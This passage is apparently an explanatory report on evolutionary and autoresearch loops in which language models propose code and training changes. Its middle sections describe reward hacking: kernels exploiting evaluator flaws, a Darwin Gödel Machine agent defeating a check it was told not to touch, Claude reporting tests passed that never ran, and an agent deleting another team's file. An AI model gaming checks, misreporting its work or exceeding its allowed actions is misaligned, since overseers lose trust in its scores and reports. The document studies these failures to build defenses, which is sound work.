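This is evolutionary search in its simplest form, with one parent, one child at a time and no archive of alternative parents. But the agent learns from its earlier experiments and can look things up on the internet.

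In Karpathy's best-known run, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days on a model with 12 layers and kept about 20. He then applied all of them to a model with 24 layers. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the time needed to train this larger model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The changes together therefore also helped a larger model in a longer run, although Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, notes that the second model was still fairly small. Some of the changes may have stopped helping at the larger size, since the 11% is their combined effect.

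Others soon ran the same loop. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a 10.5-hour session on one GPU. Red Hat (2026) ran the loop on its own cloud platform, and SkyPilot's *Scaling Autoresearch* reports a run in which the agent had 16 GPUs. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried it overnight on a model trained on company data.

| Run | Experiments | Changes kept | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
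| Karpathy, two days | about 700 | about 20 | 11% less training time for a larger model |
| One GPU, 10.5 hours | up to 126, at 12 an hour | | 2.82% lower loss |
| Red Hat | 198 | 29 | 2.3% lower loss |
| SkyPilot, 16 GPUs, 8 hours | about 910 | | 2.87% lower loss |
| Shopify, overnight | 37 | | 19% better performance |

SkyPilot's agent ran at least seven times as many experiments as the session on one GPU and ended with almost the same gain. The easy gains in this script may therefore run out after about a hundred experiments, though the two runs used different setups. Lütke's 19% is hard to compare with the other results because Kahn's article doesn't explain what it measures.

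Extra GPUs changed how the agent searched. With one GPU it tested one change at a time, but with 16 it could test 10 to 13 combinations at once and notice when two settings affected each other. In one batch it tried six model widths, saw the trend and picked the best.

### Known techniques in new combinations

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically tune a model's settings and architecture. He replied that AutoML's architecture searches were far weaker than his approach, because a language model can write any code and learn from previous experiments.

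Many of the changes were ordinary tuning. The largest gain in the 10.5-hour session came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update to its weights. The agent also added a layer and adjusted a setting for how the model encodes word positions. A standard tuning program could have found changes like these. It would probably have missed another change, which the agent made after noticing that some of the weights had no regularization, the usual penalty that stops weights from growing too large. Skilled researchers had worked on the code for months without fixing this.

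In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related public project. The time to reach GPT-2's level fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Some of the improvement came from new architectural features written in code, based on borrowed ideas.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) found the same pattern on three training tasks, including a 12-layer version of Karpathy's model and an image classifier. The agents improved all three recipes without people choosing any experiments, but they did so by combining and transferring known techniques. None of their proposals was as structurally new as the original transformer.

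Excluding familiar ideas from a search can push it towards less familiar ones. For this reason, *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) excludes some standard mechanisms from its evolutionary search for the rule by which a reinforcement-learning system updates itself.

Companies have begun to use such loops on models for their own products. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes two at LinkedIn. The first writes a training program and repairs it until it passes automatic checks, and then engineers review it. The second starts from a working program and looks for improvements within a fixed budget of experiments.

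### Training the model that writes the changes

In all of these searches the agent's own weights stay fixed, since the model it trains is a different and much smaller one. A search can also train the model that writes its mutations. Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs*, did this with a system called EvoTune, which alternates between searching and training:

1. The model reads two earlier programs with their scores and writes several new ones, which the evaluator scores.
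2. EvoTune pairs up replies to the same prompt, matching a better program with a worse one or a working program with a broken one.
3. Training makes the better reply in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. This method is called direct preference optimization.
4. The search continues with the trained model.

Training tends to make a model's answers more alike, which hurts a search that depends on variety. EvoTune therefore starts each round of training from the original model, using good programs from the whole search. It also uses a version of the training method that discourages the model from dropping any kind of answer it used to give. On bin packing with the smallest model, this version found better programs than the standard one, and more of them had distinct scores.

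The experiments used three small models and three puzzles: packing items into as few bins as possible, finding a short route through a set of cities, and fitting blocks onto a grid. Each search produced 22,400 programs. The table shows how much smaller the gap to the best possible solution was with training than without it. The figures are averages over ten runs for the 50 best programs, tested on new examples of the same puzzle.

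| Model | Bins | Route | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 15% | 0.2% | 15% |
| Granite 3.1, 2 billion | 5% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini, 3.8 billion | 12% | 1.4% | 8% |

The trained models did better than the frozen ones in all nine comparisons, though a few of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. On the bin-packing examples used in the search, the trained models did at least as well after 16,000 programs as the frozen ones did after 22,400. But these comparisons count only programs, not the compute used for training, so a frozen model given the same total compute might have caught up.

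Unlike Surina and colleagues, who tested the evolved programs on new examples, *ThetaEvolve* tested its trained models on new kinds of problem. At each step, its system draws 32 parent programs and has the model write 16 changes to each, which gives 512 new programs. It then updates the model's weights with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that GEPA was compared against. The system penalizes programs that copy one already in the archive, because otherwise the model could learn to repeat its best answer.

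The experiments used models with 1.5 and 8 billion weights on open mathematical problems. The scores below are averages over three runs.

| Problem | Model | Frozen | Trained | Steps, frozen and trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles into a square (higher is better) | 1.5B | 2.099 | 2.350 | 600 and 200 |
| | 8B | 2.63595 | 2.63598 | 100 and 65 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5B | 1.677 | 1.641 | 600 and 200 |
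| | 8B | 1.549 | 1.521 | 100 and 65 |
| Hadamard matrix (higher is better) | 1.5B | 0.492 | 0.481 | 300 and 100 |
| | 8B | 0.552 | 0.570 | 100 and 65 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 8B | 0.942 | 0.944 | 100 and 65 |

The trained model had a better average than the frozen model in six of the seven comparisons, with far fewer steps. The exception was the smaller model on the Hadamard problem, where the frozen model did slightly better on average with three times as many steps. The trained model still produced the best single result on that problem.

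Training mattered little for circle packing with the larger model, which beat AlphaEvolve's published score of 2.63586 even when frozen. Assumpção and colleagues also beat that score with a frozen model of 30 billion weights. Their system did substantially worse than ThetaEvolve on the first and second autocorrelation inequality problems, but training is not the only difference between the two systems.

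### Does the trained model propose better changes?

A better final score could come from a better model or from lucky discoveries during the search. To separate the two, *ThetaEvolve* took the smaller model after 150 steps of training on circle packing, froze it and started a new search from the original program. This search improved faster and reached a better score than one with the untrained model, though the score was not quite as good as when training continued throughout.

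The model might have remembered good solutions to the circle-packing problem it trained on, so its results on problems it had not trained on are more informative. On those problems, its average score was clearly higher than the untrained model's, and it often matched or beat models trained on them. Its best scores were only slightly higher.

Two further experiments help explain what the model had learned. Training did not help when the reward depended only on producing a valid edit in the right format. The average on the third autocorrelation inequality was 1.678, no better than the frozen model's 1.677. When every attempt during training started from the original program, the result was worse than a search with no training. A small model almost never reaches an advanced program from the original in one step, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. It learns much more when the archive supplies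 partly improved programs to start from.

This is good evidence that training can make a model better at improving solutions, and that some of the skill carries over to new problems. The evidence is narrow, though, because the transferred model came from the best of three runs and the new problems were also mathematical optimization tasks in the same format. Nobody has shown that training on circle packing makes a model better at improving a coding agent or a training script.

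An agent can also edit weights directly instead of training them. In *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), agents looked for such edits to a small model that reads images and text. The searches narrowed early. One run on Arabic handwriting tried only about four kinds of edit in 25 attempts, and the larger runs used 27% to 68% of their attempts to check results on held-out cases. *Edits Without Abilities* recommends that the agent propose two or three quite different kinds of edit and let a person choose between them before it continues.

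### Why a loop cannot retrain a frontier model at every step

ThetaEvolve can update weights at every step because each update slightly adjusts a small existing model. A new frontier model has to be trained from scratch, on far more text and with far more chips.

Suppose one such training run takes 100 days on 50,000 GPUs, at $2 per GPU per hour. It uses 120 million GPU-hours and costs $240 million. Testing 700 changes this way, one after another, would take about 190 years and cost $168 billion. By comparison, 700 five-minute runs on one GPU take about 58 GPU-hours and cost $117.

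Running the tests in parallel would save time but not money. Even with an unlimited budget, a search that builds on its earlier results could complete only three or four generations a year. A loop that improves training recipes therefore has to rely on proxy experiments, short training runs of small models that stand in for the full-scale run.

### When a short run picks the wrong recipe

A proxy doesn't have to predict how well the large model will score. It only has to rank the recipes in the right order, and a short run can get the order wrong. Suppose that recipes A and B have these losses after a run n times as long as the proxy:

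A: 2.0 + 2.0/√n

B: 2.2 + 1.5/√n

| Length of run | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 4.00 | 3.70 |
| n = 6.25 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| n = 100 | 2.20 | 2.35 |

B's loss falls faster at first but levels off at a higher value. A loop that tests only short runs would choose B, and more short tests would only add evidence for the wrong choice.

Halving the batch size could be a change of this kind. The model then gets about twice as many updates in five minutes, which matters a lot in such a short run. Updates are much less scarce in a run of several months. A frontier lab also divides each batch among thousands of chips, and a smaller batch could leave them underused.

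A related problem is that autoresearch's results can depend on the hardware. *Large Discovery Models* (2026), which uses autoresearch as a test case, observes that under a fixed time limit, a change can help only by letting the model process more text or learn more from each piece. How much text a model can process in five minutes depends on the chip. According to adlrocha, autoresearch tunes the script for one GPU, so its results don't transfer to other machines.

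Some qualities don't show up in small models. If a small model fails every hard programming task whichever training recipe is used, its scores on those tasks can't be used to compare recipes. A five-minute run on one GPU also can't reveal a fault that appears only after weeks of training or only when thousands of chips work together.

Proxies are more reliable for changes that work for the same reason at every size, such as a faster kernel that computes the same result or the correction of a mistake. Karpathy's test on the 24-layer model is encouraging because it used a larger model and a longer run, but its two-hour run is still far shorter than training runs that last for months.

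Karpathy expects the frontier labs to close this gap in stages, with many agents tuning small models and the most promising ideas moving up to larger ones. Suppose a lab tests 1,000 changes, and each stage keeps the best tenth and spends ten times as much on each test. Four stages then cost

1,000 × 1 + 100 × 10 + 10 × 100 + 1 × 1,000 = 4,000 units,

compared with 1,000,000 units for testing every change at the largest size. But the cheapest tests make the largest cut, eliminating 900 of the 1,000 changes. A recipe like A, which only becomes the better choice in runs more than six times as long, could easily be among them.

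## When the search exploits its own test

A test that uses little compute can eliminate a helpful change. A short training run, for example, may reject a recipe whose benefits appear only later. A flawed test can also promote a change that doesn't help. A kernel that skips its calculation is extremely fast, so it will rise to the top of the archive if the evaluator misses its wrong answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a candidate gets a high score without producing the result that the score is meant to measure.

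Reward hacking doesn't require an intention to cheat. Even a blind search will find a flaw in the test if it runs for long enough, and the loop then copies the candidate that exploits it, as it would any other improvement. A language model may find the flaw sooner because it has learned how programmers usually write tests.

### How one false pass fills the archive

Suppose a kernel evaluator has a flaw that one mutation in 1,000 exploits. An engineer who tries ten changes by hand has a 1% chance of hitting it, while a search that tests 5,000 candidates has a 99.3% chance.

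Selection then multiplies the false result. Take a population of 100 kernels, in which 99 honest ones run 1.2 times as fast as the original and a false one appears to run 10 times as fast. In each generation, the loop draws 100 parents in proportion to their scores, and their children replace the whole population. If children score the same as their parents and x is the share of false kernels, the expected share in the next generation is about

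x′ = 10x / (10x + 1.2(1 − x)).

| Generation | False kernels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 98% |

A false pass with a smaller apparent speedup spreads more slowly. A kernel that appears to run 1.5 times as fast as the original needs about 21 generations to fill half the population, and it may be lost by chance before then. An archive that never discards anything would keep the valid kernels, but the loop would still draw more and more of its parents from the false kernel and its descendants.

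Flaws in tests are common. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work on the command line. Frontier models could cheat on 323 of the tasks (16%) when given only the task description.

Longer searches also find more of these flaws. In the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents optimized code against visible tests, and researchers scored the same code on hidden ones. In 73.8% of the kernel optimizations, the visible score rose but the hidden score didn't. Across the experiments, the share of such cases grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These cases include ordinary overfitting as well as outright cheating.

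### Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI, which later helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), announced the AI CUDA Engineer. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. The system translated operations from PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, into CUDA kernels and then used evolutionary search to make the kernels faster. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). It also released an archive of about 30,000 kernels, which Lange and others called a "Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset" in the original report.

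Outside users found the problem within days. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one of them measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup, and that Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the fault to a subtle error in the code. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) also credits an outside user who had examined some of the kernels. By February 24, Sakana had published a correction acknowledging that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

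KernelBench, the set of 250 tasks that Sakana used, had a known weakness. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), its evaluator ran the correct reference program before the candidate, so a candidate could take the reference program's results from memory instead of computing its own.

Sakana's researchers later measured the effect of such loopholes in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A revised system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some of the kernels that exploited loopholes had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Some skipped work that the task's design made redundant, and others stored the answers for particular inputs.

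Lange and colleagues then built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel under varied conditions and measures its speed in several ways. On this benchmark, their search still found kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's for the forward pass, the calculation that produces a network's output. These gains were real but far smaller than the first announcement had claimed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's false perfect score

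The AI CUDA Engineer exploited a mistake in the evaluator's code. In a side experiment with the DGM, an agent defeated a check that was working as intended.

The experiment concerned hallucinated tool use. When a conversation grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool command and its output as plain text without running anything. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI notes that such a false record can mislead the agent later, when it reads the record back and assumes its changes were tested.

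Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search of 150 iterations to stop this behaviour. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three programming tasks, giving up to one point for a log without invented tool use and up to one more for using real tools throughout. One agent legitimately averaged 1.67, partly by removing invented tool calls from the model's output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but it did so through a change that its instructions prohibited. The change prevented the check from detecting invented tool use and left the underlying problem in place.

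Selection by score alone would have favored the second agent. The researchers had hidden the check's code from the agents during self-modification, and they found that the agents cheated more often without this precaution. But hiding the code wasn't enough, because the check depended on evidence that the agent's own code produced. The researchers caught the false score by reviewing the DGM's record of every change.

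### AlphaEvolve and the Gemini probes

Google has also used evolutionary search to improve a safety component called a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes take very little extra compute because the model produces that activity anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for a better design, starting from a standard one called an attention probe.

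The search tested about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap in test error between the starting probe and the best possible one. The main measure is a weighted error that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. The table compares the starting probe with two from the search, all on held-out data.

| | Starting probe | Early in the search | End of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
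| Weighted test error | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. The score that guided the search left out jailbreaks and very long harmless prompts, and the evolved probes did worse on both measures in the last two rows. But they missed fewer attacks in another held-out set, in which Gemini had rewritten the requests as stories. The large improvement on long prompts outweighed the losses, but the losses did not show up in the optimized score.

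The held-out results also improved less than the optimized score. Kramár and colleagues attribute this partly to noise. A probe's accuracy depends on the random numbers that set its starting weights, so some designs scored well by luck, and the researchers think a large early improvement came from such luck. If 2,500 equally good designs each got one noisy score, the best would appear about 3.5 standard deviations better than it was. Training each design four times and averaging the scores would halve that error. Kramár and colleagues added repeated training runs to the evaluator, so every test takes more compute.

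They also found a clear case of reward hacking when they used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks for testing the probes. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, and the search came to produce prompts so long that they crashed the server. Counting a missing response as a failure mostly fixed this. Kramár and colleagues found such surprises common. They recommend starting with a small run, comparing its optimized score with measures that the search doesn't use, and repairing the evaluator before a larger run.

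This work informed the probes Google has put into Gemini. For their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose a human-designed probe that performed about as well as AlphaEvolve's.

### What each defense misses

The searches described so far rely on four main defenses.

| Defense | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness by construction | the search can change only things that cannot affect the answer | errors in measuring speed, and any goal that nobody wrote down |
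| Held-out tests | the final candidate faces cases that the search never used | flaws that both sets of tests share |
| Randomized checks | the evaluator generates new inputs for each test | rare inputs, and cheats that don't depend on the input |
| Human review | people read the winning code | most of the archive, and faults that are hard to see in code |

Correctness by construction is the strongest guarantee where it applies, as with the tile sizes in the Gemini kernel, but it rules out most of the search space. A system that rewrites whole kernels needs another guarantee. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes written requirements for exactly what a kernel must do, which someone would still have to enforce. One is that the kernel must be correct for every matrix shape it claims to support. Sakana's evaluation had no such requirement and tested only some shapes.

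Held-out tests are the best way to detect noise and overfitting, but they would not have caught a kernel that copied the reference program's results, since it could have copied them on every new case too. They also become less reliable with reuse, because each time people look at held-out results and adjust the evaluator, as Kramár and colleagues recommend, those results become part of the search. A final claim therefore needs testing on cases that nobody has looked at.

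Randomized checks catch a kernel that has memorized its answers, but not one that copies a fresh answer from the reference program. They can also miss errors when the inputs vary too little. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* points out that KernelBench varied the numbers but not the matrix shapes, memory layout or hardware, and gives an example of a kernel that passed despite coordinating its parallel calculations incorrectly. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later used a wider variety of random numbers and changed the problem sizes, after outside teams helped expose the benchmark's weaknesses.

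People caught the DGM's false score only because they could follow a short record of changes. Nobody can read thousands of candidates closely, and evolved code can be hard to understand. Late in the probe search, the best programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one prompt included a request for crazy suggestions.

Language models can do some of the reading. The reviewers that Lange and colleagues built judged 73% to 82% of kernels correctly, depending on the type of error, in small tests where half the kernels were faulty. At 80% accuracy, a model reviewing 5,000 kernels, five of which gamed the benchmark, would miss one of the five and wrongly reject 999 legitimate kernels. Reviewing only the fastest kernels makes more sense. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes doing this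 with Sakana's archive. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel that had passed its tests and, if they found it gamed the benchmark, moved on to the next fastest.

Having a model criticize its own work is less dependable. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, this reduced cheating on kernels by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, had no consistent effect on algorithm problems and sometimes made cheating more common.

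Other safeguards use few enough resources to apply to every candidate. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) combines automatic code inspection with isolation from the evaluator's settings. It also includes prompts that discourage cheating, but doesn't rely on the model to follow them. A test that agents can pass only by cheating is also useful. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a benchmark that contained one by accident. Some agents passed it, which revealed that they had been reading the stored answers.

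A self-improving search can produce agents that cheat less. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that reward hacking declined from one selected agent to the next on 38 kernel-writing cases outside the benchmark that guided the search. In that system, the feedback an agent saw while working was separate from the grade that decided whether it survived. The researchers couldn't tell which changes had caused the decline, so it may not happen in other searches.

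### How often the model that writes the changes cheats

The model that writes the mutations also affects how many cheats an evaluator has to catch. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, tests 20 models in 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage and deleted a file another team was using. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

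| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the default model in Google's AlphaEvolve service for about four weeks in the autumn of 2026. It may cheat at a quite different rate in an evolutionary search than as an agent with tools, since a model that only proposes edits to a marked block of code has fewer ways to cheat.

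Cheating rates also depend on the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. AISI's cybersecurity tests gave a much narrower range for some earlier models, from 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that the researchers suspect training methods instead. Choosing a more capable model to write the changes is therefore not a reliable way to reduce cheating.

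If Gray Swan's rates did carry over, a search with 5,000 mutations would contain about 40 attempted cheats with GPT-6.2 Astra and 3,140 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the evaluator catches 999 out of 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through would be 4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 96% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

One successful cheat can also make the model cheat more often, because many systems include earlier high-scoring programs in the prompt. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this kind of exposure with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the shared record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". An evolutionary search should therefore remove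 any false pass it discovers from the archive, along with any descendants that use the same trick, because a program with a low score or a warning label may still appear in prompts as an example.

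## How much foresight these searches use

Even with a sound evaluator, an evolutionary search still has to find changes worth keeping. The evidence indicates that these searches don't need long-range plans but do depend on a model that can guess which changes are worth trying. Many people see evolutionary search as a possible route to recursive self-improvement because it seems to need no planning, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

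### The argument that no planning is needed

The argument has three premises:

1. Biological evolution built complex organs without foresight.
2. A language model can supply variation.
3. An automatic evaluator can supply selection.

If all three hold, repeated local changes can improve an AI system even though no part of the system plans.

The eye is the usual example from biology. A patch of light-sensitive cells lets an animal tell light from dark. If the patch lies in a pit, the animal can also tell where the light comes from. Narrowing the pit's opening produces a crude image, and a lens sharpens it. Each stage helped the animals that had it, so natural selection could keep it without a plan for a complete eye.

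Natural selection worked on huge populations for hundreds of millions of years, while an AI search may test only a few thousand candidates. The AI search needs fewer tries because a language model's changes are much better than random ones, as Lehman and colleagues found in their bug-repair experiment. The model can partly predict what will work, so the search, unlike natural selection, is not blind.

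A language model may also stop proposing useful changes. It mostly draws on ideas from its training data, and a weak model can make results worse overall, as GPT-3.5 did in the Self-Taught Optimizer. However, a series of familiar changes can still produce an unfamiliar program. AlphaEvolve's search for faster ways to multiply matrices started from a standard optimization program. Novikov and colleagues report that 15 mutations led to a much better version, with changes to the starting values, the error measure and the use of random noise.

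One objection to the third premise is that a score only stands in for what people want, whereas natural selection acts on survival itself. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored evolved programs for programming-contest problems on hidden tests and found that two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its visible score had risen. The objection is weaker for goals that are easy to measure, such as the speed of a kernel whose outputs must stay the same. The argument is therefore strongest for software like kernels and schedulers, and weaker for qualities that no automatic test captures well.

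Even if the premises hold, the loop might contribute little. A model might write an equally good program if someone simply asked it many times, in which case the gains would come from what the model already knows.

### Foresight in one change and across a search

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 reads the log of a failed task and proposes a feature that should help. This foresight extends only to a single mutation. Looking further ahead would mean choosing a change for what it makes possible later, even if it doesn't raise the score now, and the system has no step that does this. Its archive kept the weaker ancestors of its best agent without any prediction of how their descendants would do.

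A simple calculation shows when the lack of a plan is costly. Suppose an improvement needs three particular changes, and each mutation has an independent 10% chance of making each of them. If each change raises the score, a loop that keeps every gain needs about 18 tries on average, since it can collect the changes in any order. If the score rises only when all three are present, and the loop discards everything that doesn't raise it, one mutation must make all three changes at once. That takes

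1 / 0.1³ = 1,000

tries on average. An archive reduces this number by keeping candidates that have only one or two of the changes. A model that recognizes that the three changes belong together can write them in a single edit, so foresight within one mutation can replace a short plan.

A search can also produce results that look planned without any planning. On many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that each had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. Novikov and colleagues report that early programs were good at making large gains from poor starting points, and later ones at fine adjustments. Nobody had to plan this order, because at each stage the search kept whatever improved the current construction.

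A system can gain foresight within a mutation by running experiments before it submits a candidate. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts a persistent agent in charge of each island and lets it design and run its own experiments on a program between official evaluations. On two tasks with three language models, this produced better programs than the same system without experiments. It also needed far fewer evaluations to match the final quality of the version without experiments, at a comparable total cost. The experiments therefore mainly saved evaluations, which helps most when each evaluation is slow or expensive.

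Some systems have rudimentary foresight across the search. The agents that evolved in *Hyperagents* wrote plans for later versions into a memory file, and EvoX chooses a strategy for the next ten candidates. CodeEvolve, the open-source system by Assumpção and colleagues, uses a simpler rule that only reacts to past results, trying more exploratory changes when progress stalls and fewer when it resumes.

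### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve and CodeEvolve

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing one at a time. They ran the tests on finding faster ways to multiply matrices and on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

| Version | What changed | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | the model always received the original program, never an improved one | both |
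| No context | prompts left out the background on the problem | both |
| Small model only | one small model replaced the mixture of small and large ones | matrices |
| No evolved prompts | AlphaEvolve could not improve its own instructions | matrices |
| No full-file evolution | the search could change only the loss function, which measures the program's error | matrices |

Every removal made the results significantly worse. The paper plots average performance over three runs against the share of the computing budget used, but gives no figures for the size of each loss.

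The results suggest that AlphaEvolve needs both good individual changes and a way to accumulate them. Background information and a stronger model help it choose each change, while evolution lets later changes build on earlier ones. But the version without evolution is a weak baseline, because its model started from the same crude program every time and could not correct its own work. The comparison shows that building on earlier programs helps, but a much simpler method than an archive might work as well.

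The full CodeEvolve system mostly improves programs that already score well. In these steps, it picks the best program as a parent 34% of the time and the worst 3% on an island with ten programs. The model also receives several of the parent's ancestors and two or three other programs whose ideas it can borrow. In the other steps, a second model rewrites the prompt to encourage a different approach.

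Assumpção and colleagues compared this system with "naive evolution", which lacks these features, and with a version that always starts from the original program. They used a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. On packing 32 circles into a square, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's published score. On 26 circles, naive evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system.

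Inspirations seem to matter more than ancestors. When packing 32 circles, CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's score if the model saw inspirations without ancestors, but not if it saw ancestors without inspirations. Showing both worked best. These differences are small. CodeEvolve's best packing scored 2.93957, only 0.06% better than AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. The comparisons also count evaluations, so they don't account for the full system's longer prompts.

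### What the edits change

Records of individual searches are better evidence of how much foresight the changes involve. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model assign one or more of nine types to every edit in their 121 runs of 100 steps each. The model's labels agreed substantially with human annotators' labels on a sample of 200 edits.

The most common type of edit was tuning, which means changing a program's numerical settings, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for edits that changed a program's structure as for other edits, and 1.61 times as high for edits that made it more efficient. Edits involving outside software libraries did best, at 3.58 times, but there were only 104 of them, and they were the only type the model didn't label reliably.

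Most of the searches' effort therefore went to changes that were less likely to help. Tuning may still be worthwhile, since it is easy and can add a little to an already good program. But a standard tuning method could have done much of it. One such method, tested on 36 programs from the middle of runs, improved 22 of them.

The searches also repeated themselves. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines the same lineage had already deleted, usually about five steps earlier. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some repetition is harmless, because a deleted line can become useful again after other changes, and common lines will recur by chance. Still, a system that kept a record of why it removed lines would probably waste fewer tries.

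Most changes in these runs failed, and the winning program usually came from a short series of good ones. It was typically six steps from the original program on mathematical problems and four on contest problems. The final best score usually appeared about three-quarters of the way through a mathematical run and halfway through a contest run.

To find out whether those good changes were lucky, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 steps that had set a new best score and gave the model each step's prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original's score. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the prompt, with its parent program and examples, accounts for much of the gain. That is plausible, but the parent may already have scored above that 76%, in which case a typical new program would not have been an improvement.

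### Evolution and repeated sampling at equal cost

If building on earlier programs helps, evolution should beat asking the model for many fresh programs and keeping the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. It compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods. The first had the model write every program from scratch. The second showed the model earlier programs that had run successfully, chosen at random regardless of score.

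Writing from scratch matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method with random examples did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may have affected individual results. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, none of these methods placed more than 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve placed 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so we can't tell from this gap which of its features was responsible.

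Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches for agent scaffolds, which is closer to self-improvement. Each search designed a series of language-model calls for answering competition maths questions. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold was no better than one picked from 50 independent attempts, and both did worse on new questions than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had picked scaffolds that scored well by luck. When the researchers tested the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing one, independent sampling found a clearly better scaffold, about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

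Comparisons also depend on how researchers measure the budget. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that an evolutionary search uses about six times as many tokens to write a new program as it takes to write one from scratch, because the evolutionary prompt has to include the program being edited and part of the archive. If both methods write 1,000 programs, evolution gets about six times the compute.

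Oved and colleagues analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks and compared them with independent sampling at equal token budgets.

| Task | Evolution's score divided by sampling's |
|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.23–1.28 |
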